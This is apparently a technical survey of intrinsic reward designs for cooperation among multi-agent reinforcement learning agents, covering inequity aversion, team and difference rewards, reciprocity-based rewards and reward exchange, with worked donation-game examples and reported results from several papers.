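With a target of 45°, the penalty is zero when the agent's reward equals the average of the others' rewards, so this version rewards equality.

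Inequity aversion also penalises gaps between payoffs. Hughes and colleagues took the formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

Here N is the number of agents, α sets the penalty for being behind, and β sets the penalty for being ahead.

In games with many steps, rewards reach different agents at different times, so designers compare running totals that fade by a factor η at each step. This changes how strongly a given weight affects an agent's reward. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) uses η = 0.975, so a steady lead of 1 per step builds up to a lead of 40. A β of 0.05 then reduces the agent's reward by 2 per step. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, but a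 β that small would have almost no effect on a single round of the donation game.

A team reward pays every agent the group's total score, $G = \sum_j r_j$. In a pair this is the fixed-weight reward with λ = 1, so training has the same effect whether the game itself shares out the score or the designer adds in the partner's payoff. The difference reward is

$$D_i = G - G_{-i},$$

where $G_{-i}$ is the score the group would have had without agent i's contribution.

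### A single meeting with a partner who refuses

Suppose two agents play the donation game once, with no reputation. The table shows how much an agent's reward changes when it helps.

| Reward | Partner refuses | Partner helps |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | −1 | −1 |
| Fixed weight, λ = 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Social value orientation (weighted sum), φ = 45° | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Team reward | +2 | +2 |
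| Difference reward | +2 | +2 |
| Inequity aversion, α = 1, β = 0.5 | −5 | +1 |

The rewards that add payoffs give the same incentive in both columns. An agent that learns to help from one of these rewards will also help someone who never helps back, which leaves it open to exploitation.

Inequity aversion, by contrast, makes the effect of helping on the agent's reward depend on what the partner does. If the partner refuses, helping costs the agent 1 and puts it 4 behind (−1 against 3), so its reward changes by −1 − 4α. No positive α or β makes that worthwhile. If the partner helps, refusing would put the agent 4 ahead (3 against −1) and incur a penalty of 4β. Helping avoids that penalty, so the reward changes by −1 + 4β, which is positive when β exceeds 1/4. For a cost c and benefit b, the threshold is c/(b + c).

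Inequity aversion produces conditional cooperation even when nothing can repay the help. Here there are no later rounds, and the agent gives up a payoff of 1 to avoid ending up with more than its partner. An evaluator who saw the agent helping only those who help might mistakenly conclude that it was cultivating partners for later rounds.

The calculation assumes that the agent knows or can predict what its partner will do. When two inequity-averse agents with β = 0.5 choose at the same time, each gets 2 if both help, 1 for refusing a helper, 0 if both refuse, and less than −1 for helping a refuser. This is a stag hunt, so a pair that starts out refusing may keep refusing.

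The agent's cooperation is "conditional" only in a limited sense, because the formula compares payoffs and does not include how the partner behaved. If the agent starts the meeting 10 ahead, helping a partner who refuses to help shrinks the gap from 10 to 6 and changes the reward by −1 + 4β, so the agent helps. If it starts 10 behind, helping widens the gap even when the partner has helped, so the agent refuses. This fits the button experiment by Hughes and colleagues, where the agents that gave apples away had started with all of them. An evaluator would have to vary the partner's conduct and the agents' relative wealth separately to find out which one such an agent responds to.

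The target-angle version of social value orientation gives similar results. With a target of 45°, mutual help hits the target exactly, exploiting a helper misses it by 63°, and helping a refuser misses it by 117°. The formula therefore penalises unreturned help more than exploitation. This happens because the arctangent of a ratio doesn't distinguish an agent that gains while others lose from one that loses while others gain, an ambiguity that Demir and colleagues point out. Two papers could therefore both report on "social value orientation at 45°" even though the agent in one helps refusers and the agent in the other doesn't.

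In larger games, Hughes and colleagues found that the two halves of inequity aversion helped in different settings. Aversion to being ahead helped most in Clean Up, where two of the five agents learned to clean consistently. It worked only when most of the group had it, and the researchers call these agents "quite exploitable". Aversion to being behind helped most in Harvest, where a single agent with it could restrain the others by fining them, though the fines used up much of what the group gained. In another small game, agents averse to being behind pressed a button that took away a richer player's apples, even though they gained nothing by doing so. A positive α therefore gives agents an incentive to harm others as well as protecting them from exploitation.

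Hughes and colleagues also delayed the inequity penalty, and its benefit disappeared. They interpret this to mean that inequity aversion works partly by penalising an agent for overharvesting long before the apples run out. Some of the agents' restraint in Harvest may therefore be self-interested behaviour that the penalty helped them learn faster.

### Lazy agents and the difference reward

A team reward gives an idle agent as much as a busy one. If an agent does nothing while its teammates do well, it gets a high reward, and training makes doing nothing more likely. Researchers call the result a lazy agent.

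In the donation game, a lazy agent gains nothing by refusing to help, since refusing lowers the team's score by 2, but the agent can hardly detect that loss. Suppose n agents each decide whether to help somebody, and all but the lazy agent help at random half of the time. Their choices make the team's score vary with a standard deviation of √(n − 1), which is 3 for ten agents and 10 for 101. The number of trials an agent needs to notice the effect of its own help therefore grows in proportion to n − 1. Hughes and colleagues also note that the problem gets worse as agents are added.

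The difference reward, $D_i$, removes this noise by subtracting $G_{-i}$, which cancels the variation that comes from the other agents. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) cites a 2001 paper by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer for this reward. Nothing agent i does can change $G_{-i}$, so any action that raises $D_i$ raises the group's score by the same amount, and the incentives are the same as under the team reward. In the example, the agent gets exactly 2 when it helps and 0 when it refuses, however many others there are.

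The designer must be able to compute $G_{-i}$, which usually requires a simulator or a good model of the game. The difference reward also won't help agents discover cooperation that needs several of them at once. In a five-agent Escape Room where three must pull the lever, the group scores 17 if exactly three pull and two leave. If one puller were removed, the door would stay shut and the group would score −2, so each puller receives 19. But an agent that pulls alone gets −1, the same as under a team or selfish reward.

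Free-riding also appears in pairs, so noise can't be the whole explanation for it. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained two agents in Clean Up on the average of their rewards. (The paper carries a 2022 conference date, but the preprint dates from July 2026.) In all ten runs, one agent cleaned and the other didn't. Selfish pairs split the same way in all ten of their runs, so the team reward neither created the free rider nor removed it. Wei and colleagues did not try a difference reward, but it might not have removed the free rider either, because the apples the free rider ate counted towards the group's score.

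### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei and colleagues instead changed how the two agents' outcomes combine. Their reward, which they call altruistic and fairness preference, is

$$u = \left(a\,R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

The R's are returns, so the agent counts rewards still to come as well as those already received. The number a is the weight on the agent's own return. When ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted sum that doesn't penalize inequality, equivalent to λ = (1 − a)/a. (The paper's text gives ρ = 0 for this case, but under its formula the value is ρ = 1.) As ρ falls, the worse-off agent's return matters more.

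The Clean Up experiments used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these values, an even split of 4 apples is worth 2 to the agent. The outcome is worth 0.67 if the partner gets all 4 and 0.01 if the agent does. With ρ = 1 and the same a, these three outcomes would be worth 2, 2.8 and 1.2, so the agent would prefer to give everything away.

The formula fails for negative returns, so Wei and colleagues apply it separately to gains and losses and subtract. With their settings, helping in a single donation game is worth about +0.50 when the partner refuses to help and +2.16 when the partner helps. The agent therefore has an incentive to help in both cases, but a much stronger one when the partner helps.

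The main experiment used two agents and ten runs per method in a harder version of Clean Up, in which cleaning failed half the time. Wei and colleagues counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the cleaning action at least 50 times in a 1,000-step episode.

| Reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Group reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
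| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |

The pairs trained on the average reward cleaned almost as much in total as those trained on the new reward, but got about 40% less reward because one agent did all the cleaning. In the ordinary version of the game, both agents cleaned in six of the ten runs with the new reward.

Lowering a alone from 0.9 to 0.1 increased cleaning, but at the lowest values one agent again did most of it. Lowering ρ alone from 1 to −0.2 left total cleaning about the same but divided both the cleaning and the apples more evenly.

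The Clean Up result is good evidence that concern for equality can break up a one-sided division of labour between two agents. The evidence from Harvest is much weaker because it comes from a single random seed. The new reward produced 0.72 per step there, against 0.58 for the average reward and 0.49 for selfish agents. Each agent also trained only with a partner that had the same reward, so the experiments don't show how an agent would act with a stranger who never cleans. Wei and colleagues add that their agents rarely punish free riders.

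### When agents cannot see each other's rewards

All of these methods give an agent the other agents' rewards as numbers. That is easy in a simulator, but Mohamed and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars from different manufacturers, who have no reason to tell each other what their cars are designed to maximise.

Mohamed and colleagues let each agent estimate the other agents' rewards from its own experience. During training, an agent receives the others' observations and actions but not their rewards. It learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it observed and did, then applies that model to the others' observations and actions, in effect calculating what it would have earned in their place. It keeps a running total of these estimates for every agent and puts the totals into a standard formula, such as a fixed weight or inequity aversion. After training, it acts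 only on its own observations.

The estimates can enter learning in two ways. In self-referenced reward, they are part of the agent's reward, as in the formulas above. In self-referenced advantage, the reward depends only on the agent's own outcomes, and the estimates change the size of each learning step. An ordinary learner becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than expected for itself. With self-referenced advantage, an agent also becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than expected for the others.

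This second method makes it riskier to infer an agent's behaviour from its reward function, because training pushes the agent to help others even though its reward includes only its own payoff.

Some agents also used a look-ahead, which adds an estimate of the future reward an agent in the other's position can expect. The table shows total group reward per episode, averaged over eight runs not used for tuning. "Benevolence" is a fixed weight on the others' average outcome.

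| Learner | Escape Room (best possible 17) | Clean Up, 5 agents | Commons Harvest, 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 211 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 657 |
| Benevolence, estimates in the learning step | 15.7 | 1,286 | 416 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | −1,935 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 271 |

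Escape Room again gives the clearest evidence of generosity. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. The other agents could learn the value of pulling it because each had at some point gone through the door and earned 10, so it could recognise the same reward when another agent got it.

In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents did better with estimates of other agents' rewards than with the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards make an agent that has just eaten look much better off than one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. When the penalty for being better off was strong, agents that saw the true rewards stopped eating. The look-ahead credits the cleaner with what it is about to earn, and total reward roughly doubled when they added it to the estimates. Their explanation is plausible and fits this result, but they did not test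 it directly.

Whether to use the estimates in the reward or in the learning step depends on the formula. Inequity aversion worked well only in the reward, because in the learning step nothing penalises an agent for being ahead. Benevolence was generally safer in the learning step. The learners being compared were tuned separately, so some of the difference may come from tuning.

The method fell short in several places. In Commons Harvest, benevolent agents produced far more with true rewards than with rewards estimated by the reward model. The model had to use image features that the agent had learned for choosing actions, and the fines of 50 dominated what the model learned. The negative total for inequity aversion with true rewards comes from agents fining one another, and it varied enormously between runs.

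Benevolence in the learning step also worked less well in larger groups, because it averages over all the other agents, so the effect of helping any one of them shrinks as the group grows. In Escape Room, this method reached 69% of the best possible score with ten agents and zero with twelve. At every size tested, at least one learner without access to others' rewards solved the game, but with five agents only 3 of the 16 variants came within 10% of the best score.

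Restricting each agent's view to a 15-by-15 window caused the worst failure. Inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead then earned nothing in Clean Up unless they also had memory. They still estimated others' rewards accurately, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, so the look-ahead was the likely problem. Mohamed and colleagues confirmed this by adding the look-ahead to agents that saw the true rewards. Those agents' harvest fell from 573 apples to none. Agents with benevolence in the learning step still harvested about 1,280 apples.

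In Demir and colleagues' alternative, agents that can see each other share figures for how well they are doing and pass on the latest figures they have heard for other agents. This avoids a central record, but it relies on honest reports. An agent could understate its earnings to attract help from others that are averse to being ahead.

### Who carries the cost

A team reward that adds the agents' payoffs does not depend on which agent gives something up. Payoffs of 2 and 2 produce the same reward as payoffs of 4 and 0.

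Of the settings Mohamed and colleagues tested in Clean Up, benevolent agents with true rewards had the second-highest total reward but one of the worst distributions. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned, although its reward gave the same weight to others' outcomes as the other agents' rewards did. So rewarding agents for others' outcomes doesn't guarantee that every agent learns to help, and an evaluator should test each agent individually.

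Agents trained with inequity aversion, estimated rewards and the look-ahead shared the work much more evenly. The poorest agent earned 252 apples, compared with an average of 271, and the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, compared with an equal share of 40%. The group's total was about 12% lower than with benevolence and true rewards.

In Escape Room, somebody has to lose a point in every episode, so agents can share the loss only by taking turns. Without further changes, the same three agents always pulled the lever while the other two left with 10 points each. Mohamed and colleagues added a ledger that reduces the reward an agent gets from its gains if it has been ahead in past episodes. With the ledger, inequity-averse agents shared the lever in all eight runs, and even the lowest-scoring agent gained 1.27 points per episode, but the group's total fell from 17 to 13.1.

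The loss came from poor coordination. Each agent pulled the lever at the first step about 35% of the time, apparently independently of the others. If so, exactly three of the five would pull it only 18% of the time. Giving the agents an accurate shared ledger didn't help, because they still had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

An even distribution doesn't prove concern for others, however. In Commons Harvest, the agents with the best score for combining high and equal returns were a control group rewarded only with their own payoff multiplied by a constant. They had no information about anyone else's outcomes, yet they harvested 302 apples, compared with 211 for ordinary selfish agents.

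### Agents that earn or value different things

Comparing payoffs makes sense only if the payoffs mean the same thing for both agents. Demir and colleagues give the example of a prisoner with an earlier conviction, whose sentence is five years longer whatever either prisoner does. Similarly, subtracting 5 from one player's payoff in every outcome of the donation game leaves that player always behind, so an inequity-averse agent in that position never helps. An inequity-averse agent in the other position is always ahead, and if its β is above 1/4, it helps even a partner who refuses to help.

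Demir and colleagues found the same kind of distortion in Harvest with ten agents, when apples were worth 1.5 to half of them and 0.5 to the rest. Under inequity aversion, the low earners received such heavy penalties for earning less than others that they stopped moving. Under the target-angle version of social value orientation, the low earners selectively zapped the high earners, which narrowed the gap by removing each zapped agent from the game for 25 steps.

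Their main remedy rescales each agent's running total by the lowest and highest values it has reached so far, so that agents are compared by how well each is doing by its own standards. They also let the designer give a larger social weight to agents with more influence on the game. With these changes and the local exchange of figures, low earners in Harvest no longer singled out high earners. In a simpler game where two agents can take each other's coins, both learned not to.

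Rescaling may make a badly off agent look fine by its own standards, which leaves others no incentive to help it. The experiments don't address this drawback. Whether it is acceptable depends on whether the designer cares about unequal outcomes or only about unequal cooperation.

A related problem is that an agent that judges others by its own rewards can overestimate how much its help benefits them. Suppose an agent with λ = 0.5 gives up 1 to help its partner in the donation game. The agent would value the benefit at 3, but its partner values it at only 1. The agent estimates that helping is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = +0.5, so it helps. With the partner's true payoff, helping is worth −1 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. The pair gains nothing, because the agent gives up as much as its partner receives.

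Mohamed and colleagues tested a milder mismatch, in which two of five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2. The agents' estimates of each other's rewards still supported cooperation, and under inequity aversion the poorest agent earned 224 with estimates, compared with 117 with true rewards. But agents that could see the difference in value didn't act on it either. In every group, the two agents that valued apples at 2 ate about as many as the others. The experiment therefore can't show how much harm a wrong estimate does when the right one would have changed the agent's behaviour.

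### Who chooses the weights

Wang and colleagues evolved the weights instead of setting them by hand. They trained 50 agents in groups of five on Clean Up and Harvest. A small neural network turned everyone's recent rewards into an intrinsic reward, and the researchers copied the networks that did best, with small random changes.

When each agent had its own network, that network was selected based on the agent's payoff. With random groups, these networks evolved to be mostly selfish, and in Clean Up the agents did no better than agents with no intrinsic reward, which earned about zero. When all five members of a group shared a network selected based on the group's total payoff, cooperation reached the level that Hughes and colleagues had achieved with hand-set inequity aversion. In Clean Up, the successful networks rewarded an agent when others were rewarded. Harvest seemed to need a more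 complicated rule.

Individual networks did succeed under one other arrangement, in which Wang and colleagues grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so agents that cleaned a lot played with each other. Helping then brought an agent better partners, and a network that encouraged helping raised its own agent's score. A designer who tunes λ by each agent's own score should therefore expect the search to push λ towards zero, unless the training set-up gives agents some benefit in return for helping.

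## Rewarding reciprocity on purpose

An agent whose reward gives a fixed weight to others' payoffs will help a partner who never helps back. To prevent this exploitation, some designers reward an agent for responding to how its partner behaves, and others let agents reward each other for help. These methods can get selfish learners to cooperate, but they also bring repayment back into training, which makes it harder to tell whether an agent would help without being repaid.

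### What happens to an agent that always helps

In the donation game, a selfish learner has no incentive to help a partner that always helps, so the helper gets −1 per round. If the helper instead plays tit-for-tat and δ = 0.9, the learner does best by helping.

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of exploitation by pairing an agent that put weight on its partner's payoff with a selfish agent trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In their prisoner's dilemma, each agent got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 4 and the other got 0. By the end of training, the cooperative agent averaged 0.7 and the PPO agent averaged 3.7.

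Two PPO agents playing each other got 1 each, so the cooperative agent raised the pair's total from 2 to 4.4, but all of the gain went to its partner. A designer who cares only about the total might accept that result, although the total would have been 6 if the partner had cooperated too.

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) gives a different reason not to train purely prosocial agents. If agents meet only cooperators in training, nobody can guarantee how they'll respond to defection. This is a good argument for including defectors in the training pool, but a designer can do that without rewarding reciprocity.

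### The Reciprocator's reward

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, designed an intrinsic reward for returning both favours and harm. They call an agent trained with it a Reciprocator.

The first step is to measure how much one player's action affects the other. Let $Q_i(s, a_i, a_j)$ be the return agent i can expect after both players act in state s. The influence of partner j on agent i is

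$$V_{j\to i} = Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) - \mathbb{E}_{a'_j}\left[Q_i(s, a_i, a'_j)\right],$$

where the second term averages over what j usually does in that state. Influence is positive if j's action left i better off than usual.

The agent then keeps a running balance of what each has done for the other:

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + V_{j\to i,t} - V_{i\to j,t}.$$

A positive balance means that the agent owes its partner. At each step the agent receives its environment reward plus a multiple of the reciprocal reward

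$$\rho_t = B_{t-1}\, V_{i\to j,t}.$$

If two players in the donation game each help half of the time, and we ignore any effect on later rounds, the partner can expect 1.5 from the agent's choice. Helping therefore has an influence of 3 − 1.5 = +1.5, and refusing has an influence of 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. The partner's choice influences the agent by the same amounts. The table shows how the first round affects the reciprocal reward in the second.

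| First round | Balance | Reciprocal reward for helping | Reciprocal reward for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner helped, agent refused | +3 | +4.5 | −4.5 |
| Both helped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both refused | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent helped, partner refused | −3 | −4.5 | +4.5 |

The balance works like a weight on others (λ) that changes every round and can become negative. When it is negative, the agent earns reward by making its partner worse off. In the donation game it can do this only by withholding help, but other games offer more harmful options.

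The formula may also be open to reward hacking. If the agent refuses once while its partner helps, and both then help in every round, their influences cancel and the balance stays at +3. The agent earns an extra 4.5 per round for reciprocating, even though the balance never falls, whereas two agents that help from the start earn nothing extra. In practice this extra reward should shrink, because the estimates of what each player usually does change during training, but it would still be worth checking for this behaviour.

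The reciprocal reward doesn't depend on future rounds. In a known last round with a balance of +3, helping lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 but raises its reciprocal reward by 9, so it has an incentive to return the favour even though no repayment can follow. This behaviour is conditional cooperation rather than reciprocity that depends on repayment. The experiments don't test this directly. In the larger of the two games, for example, the networks that chose actions had no information about the time left.

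### Reciprocators and opponent shaping

Opponent shaping means acting to influence how another agent learns. Zhou and colleagues compared Reciprocators with two earlier opponent-shaping methods, which reward agents only for their own payoffs.

LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) calculates the partner's next learning step and adjusts its own policy to do well after that step. It needs access to the partner's learning process or a model of the partner's policy, and it performed much worse with a model. MFOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping) treats a sequence of training episodes as one long game and learns by trial and error how to influence a learning partner. It therefore has to train against partners that it can repeatedly reset to their starting state.

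The table shows results against a naive learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A result of about −1 means steady mutual cooperation, and about −2 means steady mutual defection.

| Agent | Its own average reward | Naive learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| MFOS | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 |

MFOS exploited the naive learner, although two MFOS agents cooperated almost fully with each other, scoring −1.01 each. An evaluator who tested MFOS only against copies of itself would therefore miss this exploitation. Even against MFOS, the Reciprocator scored only slightly worse than its opponent, at −1.06 to MFOS's −0.98.

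These figures come from a version of the game in which the agents learned from an exact formula for their expected rewards. When Zhou and colleagues trained agents on sampled play instead, the Reciprocator still got a naive learner to cooperate, but its own cooperation rose and fell repeatedly.

They explain that once the naive learner's behaviour became predictable, its measured influence fell towards zero, because influence is measured against what the learner usually does. The reciprocal reward also shrank, so the environment reward dominated and the Reciprocator began to exploit the naive learner. The learner responded by defecting more often, which restored the reciprocal reward, and the cycle repeated. The naive learner's cooperation seems to have depended on repayment, since it fell when the Reciprocator stopped cooperating.

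The larger game was Coins, in which two players move around a grid and get 1 point for picking up any coin, but when a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. (The paper's text gives the loss as 1, but its figure gives 2, which fits the text's statement that indiscriminate collecting earns zero on average.) Facing a Reciprocator, a naive learner shifted towards its own coins without collecting fewer overall. Against MFOS, the learner collected far fewer coins because MFOS reached them first. Two Reciprocators earned about 8 points each per 32 steps, compared with about 2 in earlier published results for LOLA with a model of its partner.

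This is decent evidence that a reciprocal reward can produce cooperation between two agents that are both still learning. But it comes from only two small games, in which each agent could see the full state and the other's rewards. Zhou and colleagues also set the weight on the reciprocal reward by hand.

### Reciprocal Q-augmentation

Morri and colleagues designed a method that needs no access to the partner's rewards. The agent's reward is still its own payoff, but the method changes the value estimates the agent uses to learn its policy.

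The agent learns $Q_i(s, a_i, a_j)$ from its own rewards, along with a model that predicts the partner's action, $\hat{a}_j$. It then swaps the two players' places to estimate how well its partner is doing:

$$Q_i^C = Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) + \alpha\, Q_i(s, \hat{a}_j, a_i).$$

Suppose that in a single donation game, the agent predicts that its partner will refuse to help whatever the agent does. Helping gives the agent −1, and the agent would get 3 in its partner's place, so helping is worth −1 + 3α in total, the same as with a fixed weight of λ = α. An evaluator who read only the reward function would conclude that the agent was selfish, as with the self-referenced methods of Mohamed and colleagues.

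The agent learns a second policy, for punishment, by subtracting the extra term instead of adding it. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and adds up how much less value it gets from its partner's actions than it would expect from a cooperative partner. Once the total passes a threshold, it switches to the punishment policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again. In the donation game, each refusal by a partner who was expected to help adds 3 to the total, so with a threshold of 5 the agent would punish after two refusals.

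The table gives the two players' combined reward when the partner is a PPO agent. The switching agent learned both of its policies while playing.

| Game | Two PPO agents | Cooperative policy only, with PPO | Switching, with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (maximum 6) | 2 | 4.4 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt (maximum 8) | 4 | 6.7 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma (maximum 20) | 14 | 13.4 | 16.8 |
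| CleanUp-Lite | 14 | 18 | 16 |

In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number, and whoever names the lower number gets a bonus at the other's expense. CleanUp-Lite is a two-player version of Clean Up on a small grid.

In the prisoner's dilemma, adding punishment raised the total almost to the maximum, which requires the PPO agent to cooperate nearly all the time too. In CleanUp-Lite, the agent that never switched to punishment did best. The switching agent tried to zap its partner about 60,000 times during training, compared with 31,000 for the cooperative agent. The differences in CleanUp-Lite are smaller than the variation between runs, so they may not be real. Morri and colleagues suggest that punishment helps less when the main difficulty is coordination, which seems reasonable because a zapped partner can't clean.

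The researchers tuned the learning settings for each game to get the highest combined reward, so the group's welfare influenced how the agents learned even though they never saw each other's rewards. The experiments also didn't pair the trained PPO agents with a partner unable to punish them, so the results don't show whether the cooperation would have lasted without the threat of punishment.

### Gifts and learned incentives

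Agents can also give each other reward directly. In zero-sum gifting, each gift comes out of the giver's own reward. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues prove in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) that adding such gifts to a one-shot game creates no new equilibrium in which each player makes a fixed choice, and that nobody gives in equilibrium. Both players move at the same time, so a gift lowers the giver's payoff and can't influence the other player's move.

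Gifts can still affect learning. In the paper's stag hunt, hunting together earns each agent 2, foraging always earns 1, and hunting alone earns −2, −6 or −10. Hunting is worthwhile only if the partner hunts more than 75% of the time when the loss is 2, or more than about 92% when it is 10. Agents that could give gifts did so temporarily, early in training, which softened the loss from hunting alone, and they learned to hunt together more often.

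In a single donation game, refusing is best for a selfish agent however training begins. If the game repeats, there may also be equilibria in which a player's behaviour depends on whether it received a gift, which amounts to direct reciprocity.

In the learned-incentive method that Yang and colleagues tested in Escape Room, an agent learns which of its partners' actions to reward by estimating how the reward will change what they learn. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, point out that these rewards aren't deducted from the giver's own. They are added to the game and so change its incentives. The agent at the lever may have no other reason to pull it, so an evaluator should test what it does when its partners stop rewarding it.

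### The smallest exchange that works

Reward exchange is simpler, because every agent commits in advance to give away the same fraction of its reward. If each agent keeps a fraction s and divides the rest equally among the n − 1 others, its reward becomes

$$R'_i = s R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j.$$

Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level s* as the largest fraction of their own payoffs that agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate. In the donation game, if each player keeps a fraction s, helping changes the helper's reward by −s + 3(1 − s), which is positive when s is below 3/4. Each player must therefore give away just over a quarter of its payoff. This matches the earlier threshold of λ = 1/3, since a player that keeps three quarters of its own payoff and receives one quarter of its partner's gives the partner's payoff a third as much weight as its own.

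No formula is available for games such as Clean Up, so the researchers estimated s* by training. They first trained each agent on its own reward, then lowered s in stages until the group's total reward was no longer statistically worse than the best they had measured. Starting from selfish policies made the test more demanding because the exchange had to overcome behavior the agents had already learned.

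With seven agents, s* was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. At the lower ends of these ranges, an agent's own apple counts for 2.5 times as much as each other agent's apple in Commons Harvest, and twice as much in Clean Up. A full team reward (s = 1/7) wasn't necessary, and it did slightly worse than s* in follow-up runs, perhaps because it encourages lazy agents. Agents that hadn't first learned to be selfish could cooperate at values of s somewhat above the estimated range, so the estimates partly depend on how training began.

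After the exchange, one agent in a recorded run of Clean Up became a full-time cleaner. It ate no apples, and its only reward was its share of the others' rewards. If the others actually transfer those shares, they are repaying it for cleaning. If the designer has added the others' rewards to its own, it is cleaning because their outcomes count. The reward formula is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from training which description is right. The difference matters when the agent keeps learning after the transfers stop.

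A third game, Externality Mushrooms, shows why it's worth measuring s* before rewarding cooperation. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 divided equally among all five agents. Eating green mushrooms can serve an agent's own interest even though it looks generous. The eater gets only 0.4 at first, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so the eater later benefits when others eat green ones. Reward exchange didn't raise the group's total, and Willis and colleagues concluded that the game isn't a social dilemma by their definition. Selfish agents discovered the benefit of green mushrooms only when training added players gradually.

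### LASE: sharing more with helpful partners

Kong and colleagues vary the share according to how each partner behaves. Their method, LASE (Learning to balance Altruism and Self-interest based on Empathy), calculates how much better off the agent is after partner j's action than it would expect to be, given its predictions of what j might do:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{Q_i(\text{actual actions}) - \mathbb{E}_{a'_j}\left[Q_i(\text{same actions, but } a'_j)\right]}{(N-1)(\max Q_i - \min Q_i)}.$$

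The maximum and minimum range over j's possible actions. The agent gives j the fraction $w_{ij}$ of its reward, or nothing if the result is negative.

In a single donation game, suppose the agent expects its partner to help with probability p. If the partner helps, the agent gains 3 when it expected 3p, so it gives away a share of (3 − 3p)/3 = 1 − p. It therefore gives nearly everything to a partner it expected to refuse and nothing to one it was certain would help.

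LASE therefore rewards unexpected help, and the rewards shrink as a partner becomes reliable. The Reciprocator has a similar weakness. LASE's shrinking rewards may explain why its agents cooperated more than half of the time but not always in Kong and colleagues' analysis of the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, where a reliable partner is reason enough to cooperate, they cooperated fully. Kong and colleagues also report that LASE improved cooperation in several larger games while protecting agents from exploitation.

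The paper describes the method as a balance between altruism and self-interest, but the gift repays the agent that receives it for its help. A partner that can't help gets nothing, however badly off it is. The giver doesn't learn to be generous either, because the designer's fixed formula sets the gift. Training changes only how the agent acts in the game, and it rewards those actions with the agent's remaining payoff plus any gifts from others. If the others stopped giving, the agent would be an ordinary selfish learner that still handed over part of its reward.

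### Reciprocity from random preferences

In each training episode, Baker's method randomly divides the agents into groups and assigns random weights to how much each agent's reward depends on its own payoff and on those of its group. Each agent sees a noisy version of these weights and knows how noisy it is. The method doesn't reward reciprocity itself, but an agent has a reason to respond to how another behaves because it can't be sure whether the other is a friend. Weis and colleagues' random partners created a similar incentive by leaving agents unsure what kind of partner they faced.

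After training, Baker removed all the social weights and noise and tested the agents, which could observe that only their own payoffs counted. The game was a repeated donation game with c = 2, b = 4 and δ = 0.9 during training. Ordinary selfish agents learned to defect. Agents trained with random weights mostly cooperated with each other, and defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

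Reciprocity required agents to differ in how uncertain they were about the weights. When both saw the same noisy weights, they ended in mutual defection. When they saw different values with the same amount of noise, they cooperated but often let a constant defector exploit them. Reciprocity also never emerged when teammates shared rewards equally and knew the weights exactly. It was much more stable when some agents played as earlier versions of themselves.

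Baker also found some indirect reciprocity among three agents. One agent watched the other two play before meeting one of them for the first time, and it usually responded to that agent's record. A test of longer-lasting reputation gave weaker results. In Clean Up and Harvest, random weights improved cooperation whether or not agents were uncertain about the weights, so it's less clear that reciprocity caused the improvement.

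Reciprocity within a pair can also harm agents outside it. In a survival game with enough food for two of three agents, a single agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had formed a coalition against it.

These results show that agents can keep cooperating after the designer removes the social weights, but not that the agents are generous, because the game still repeated and partners could still reciprocate. The test against a constant cooperator doesn't settle this either, because that partner behaves just like a reciprocator until the agent defects.

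### Keeping the two terms separate

A sensible design rule is to keep the generous and reciprocal parts of the reward separate:

$$u_i = r_i + \lambda r_j + \mu \rho_i.$$

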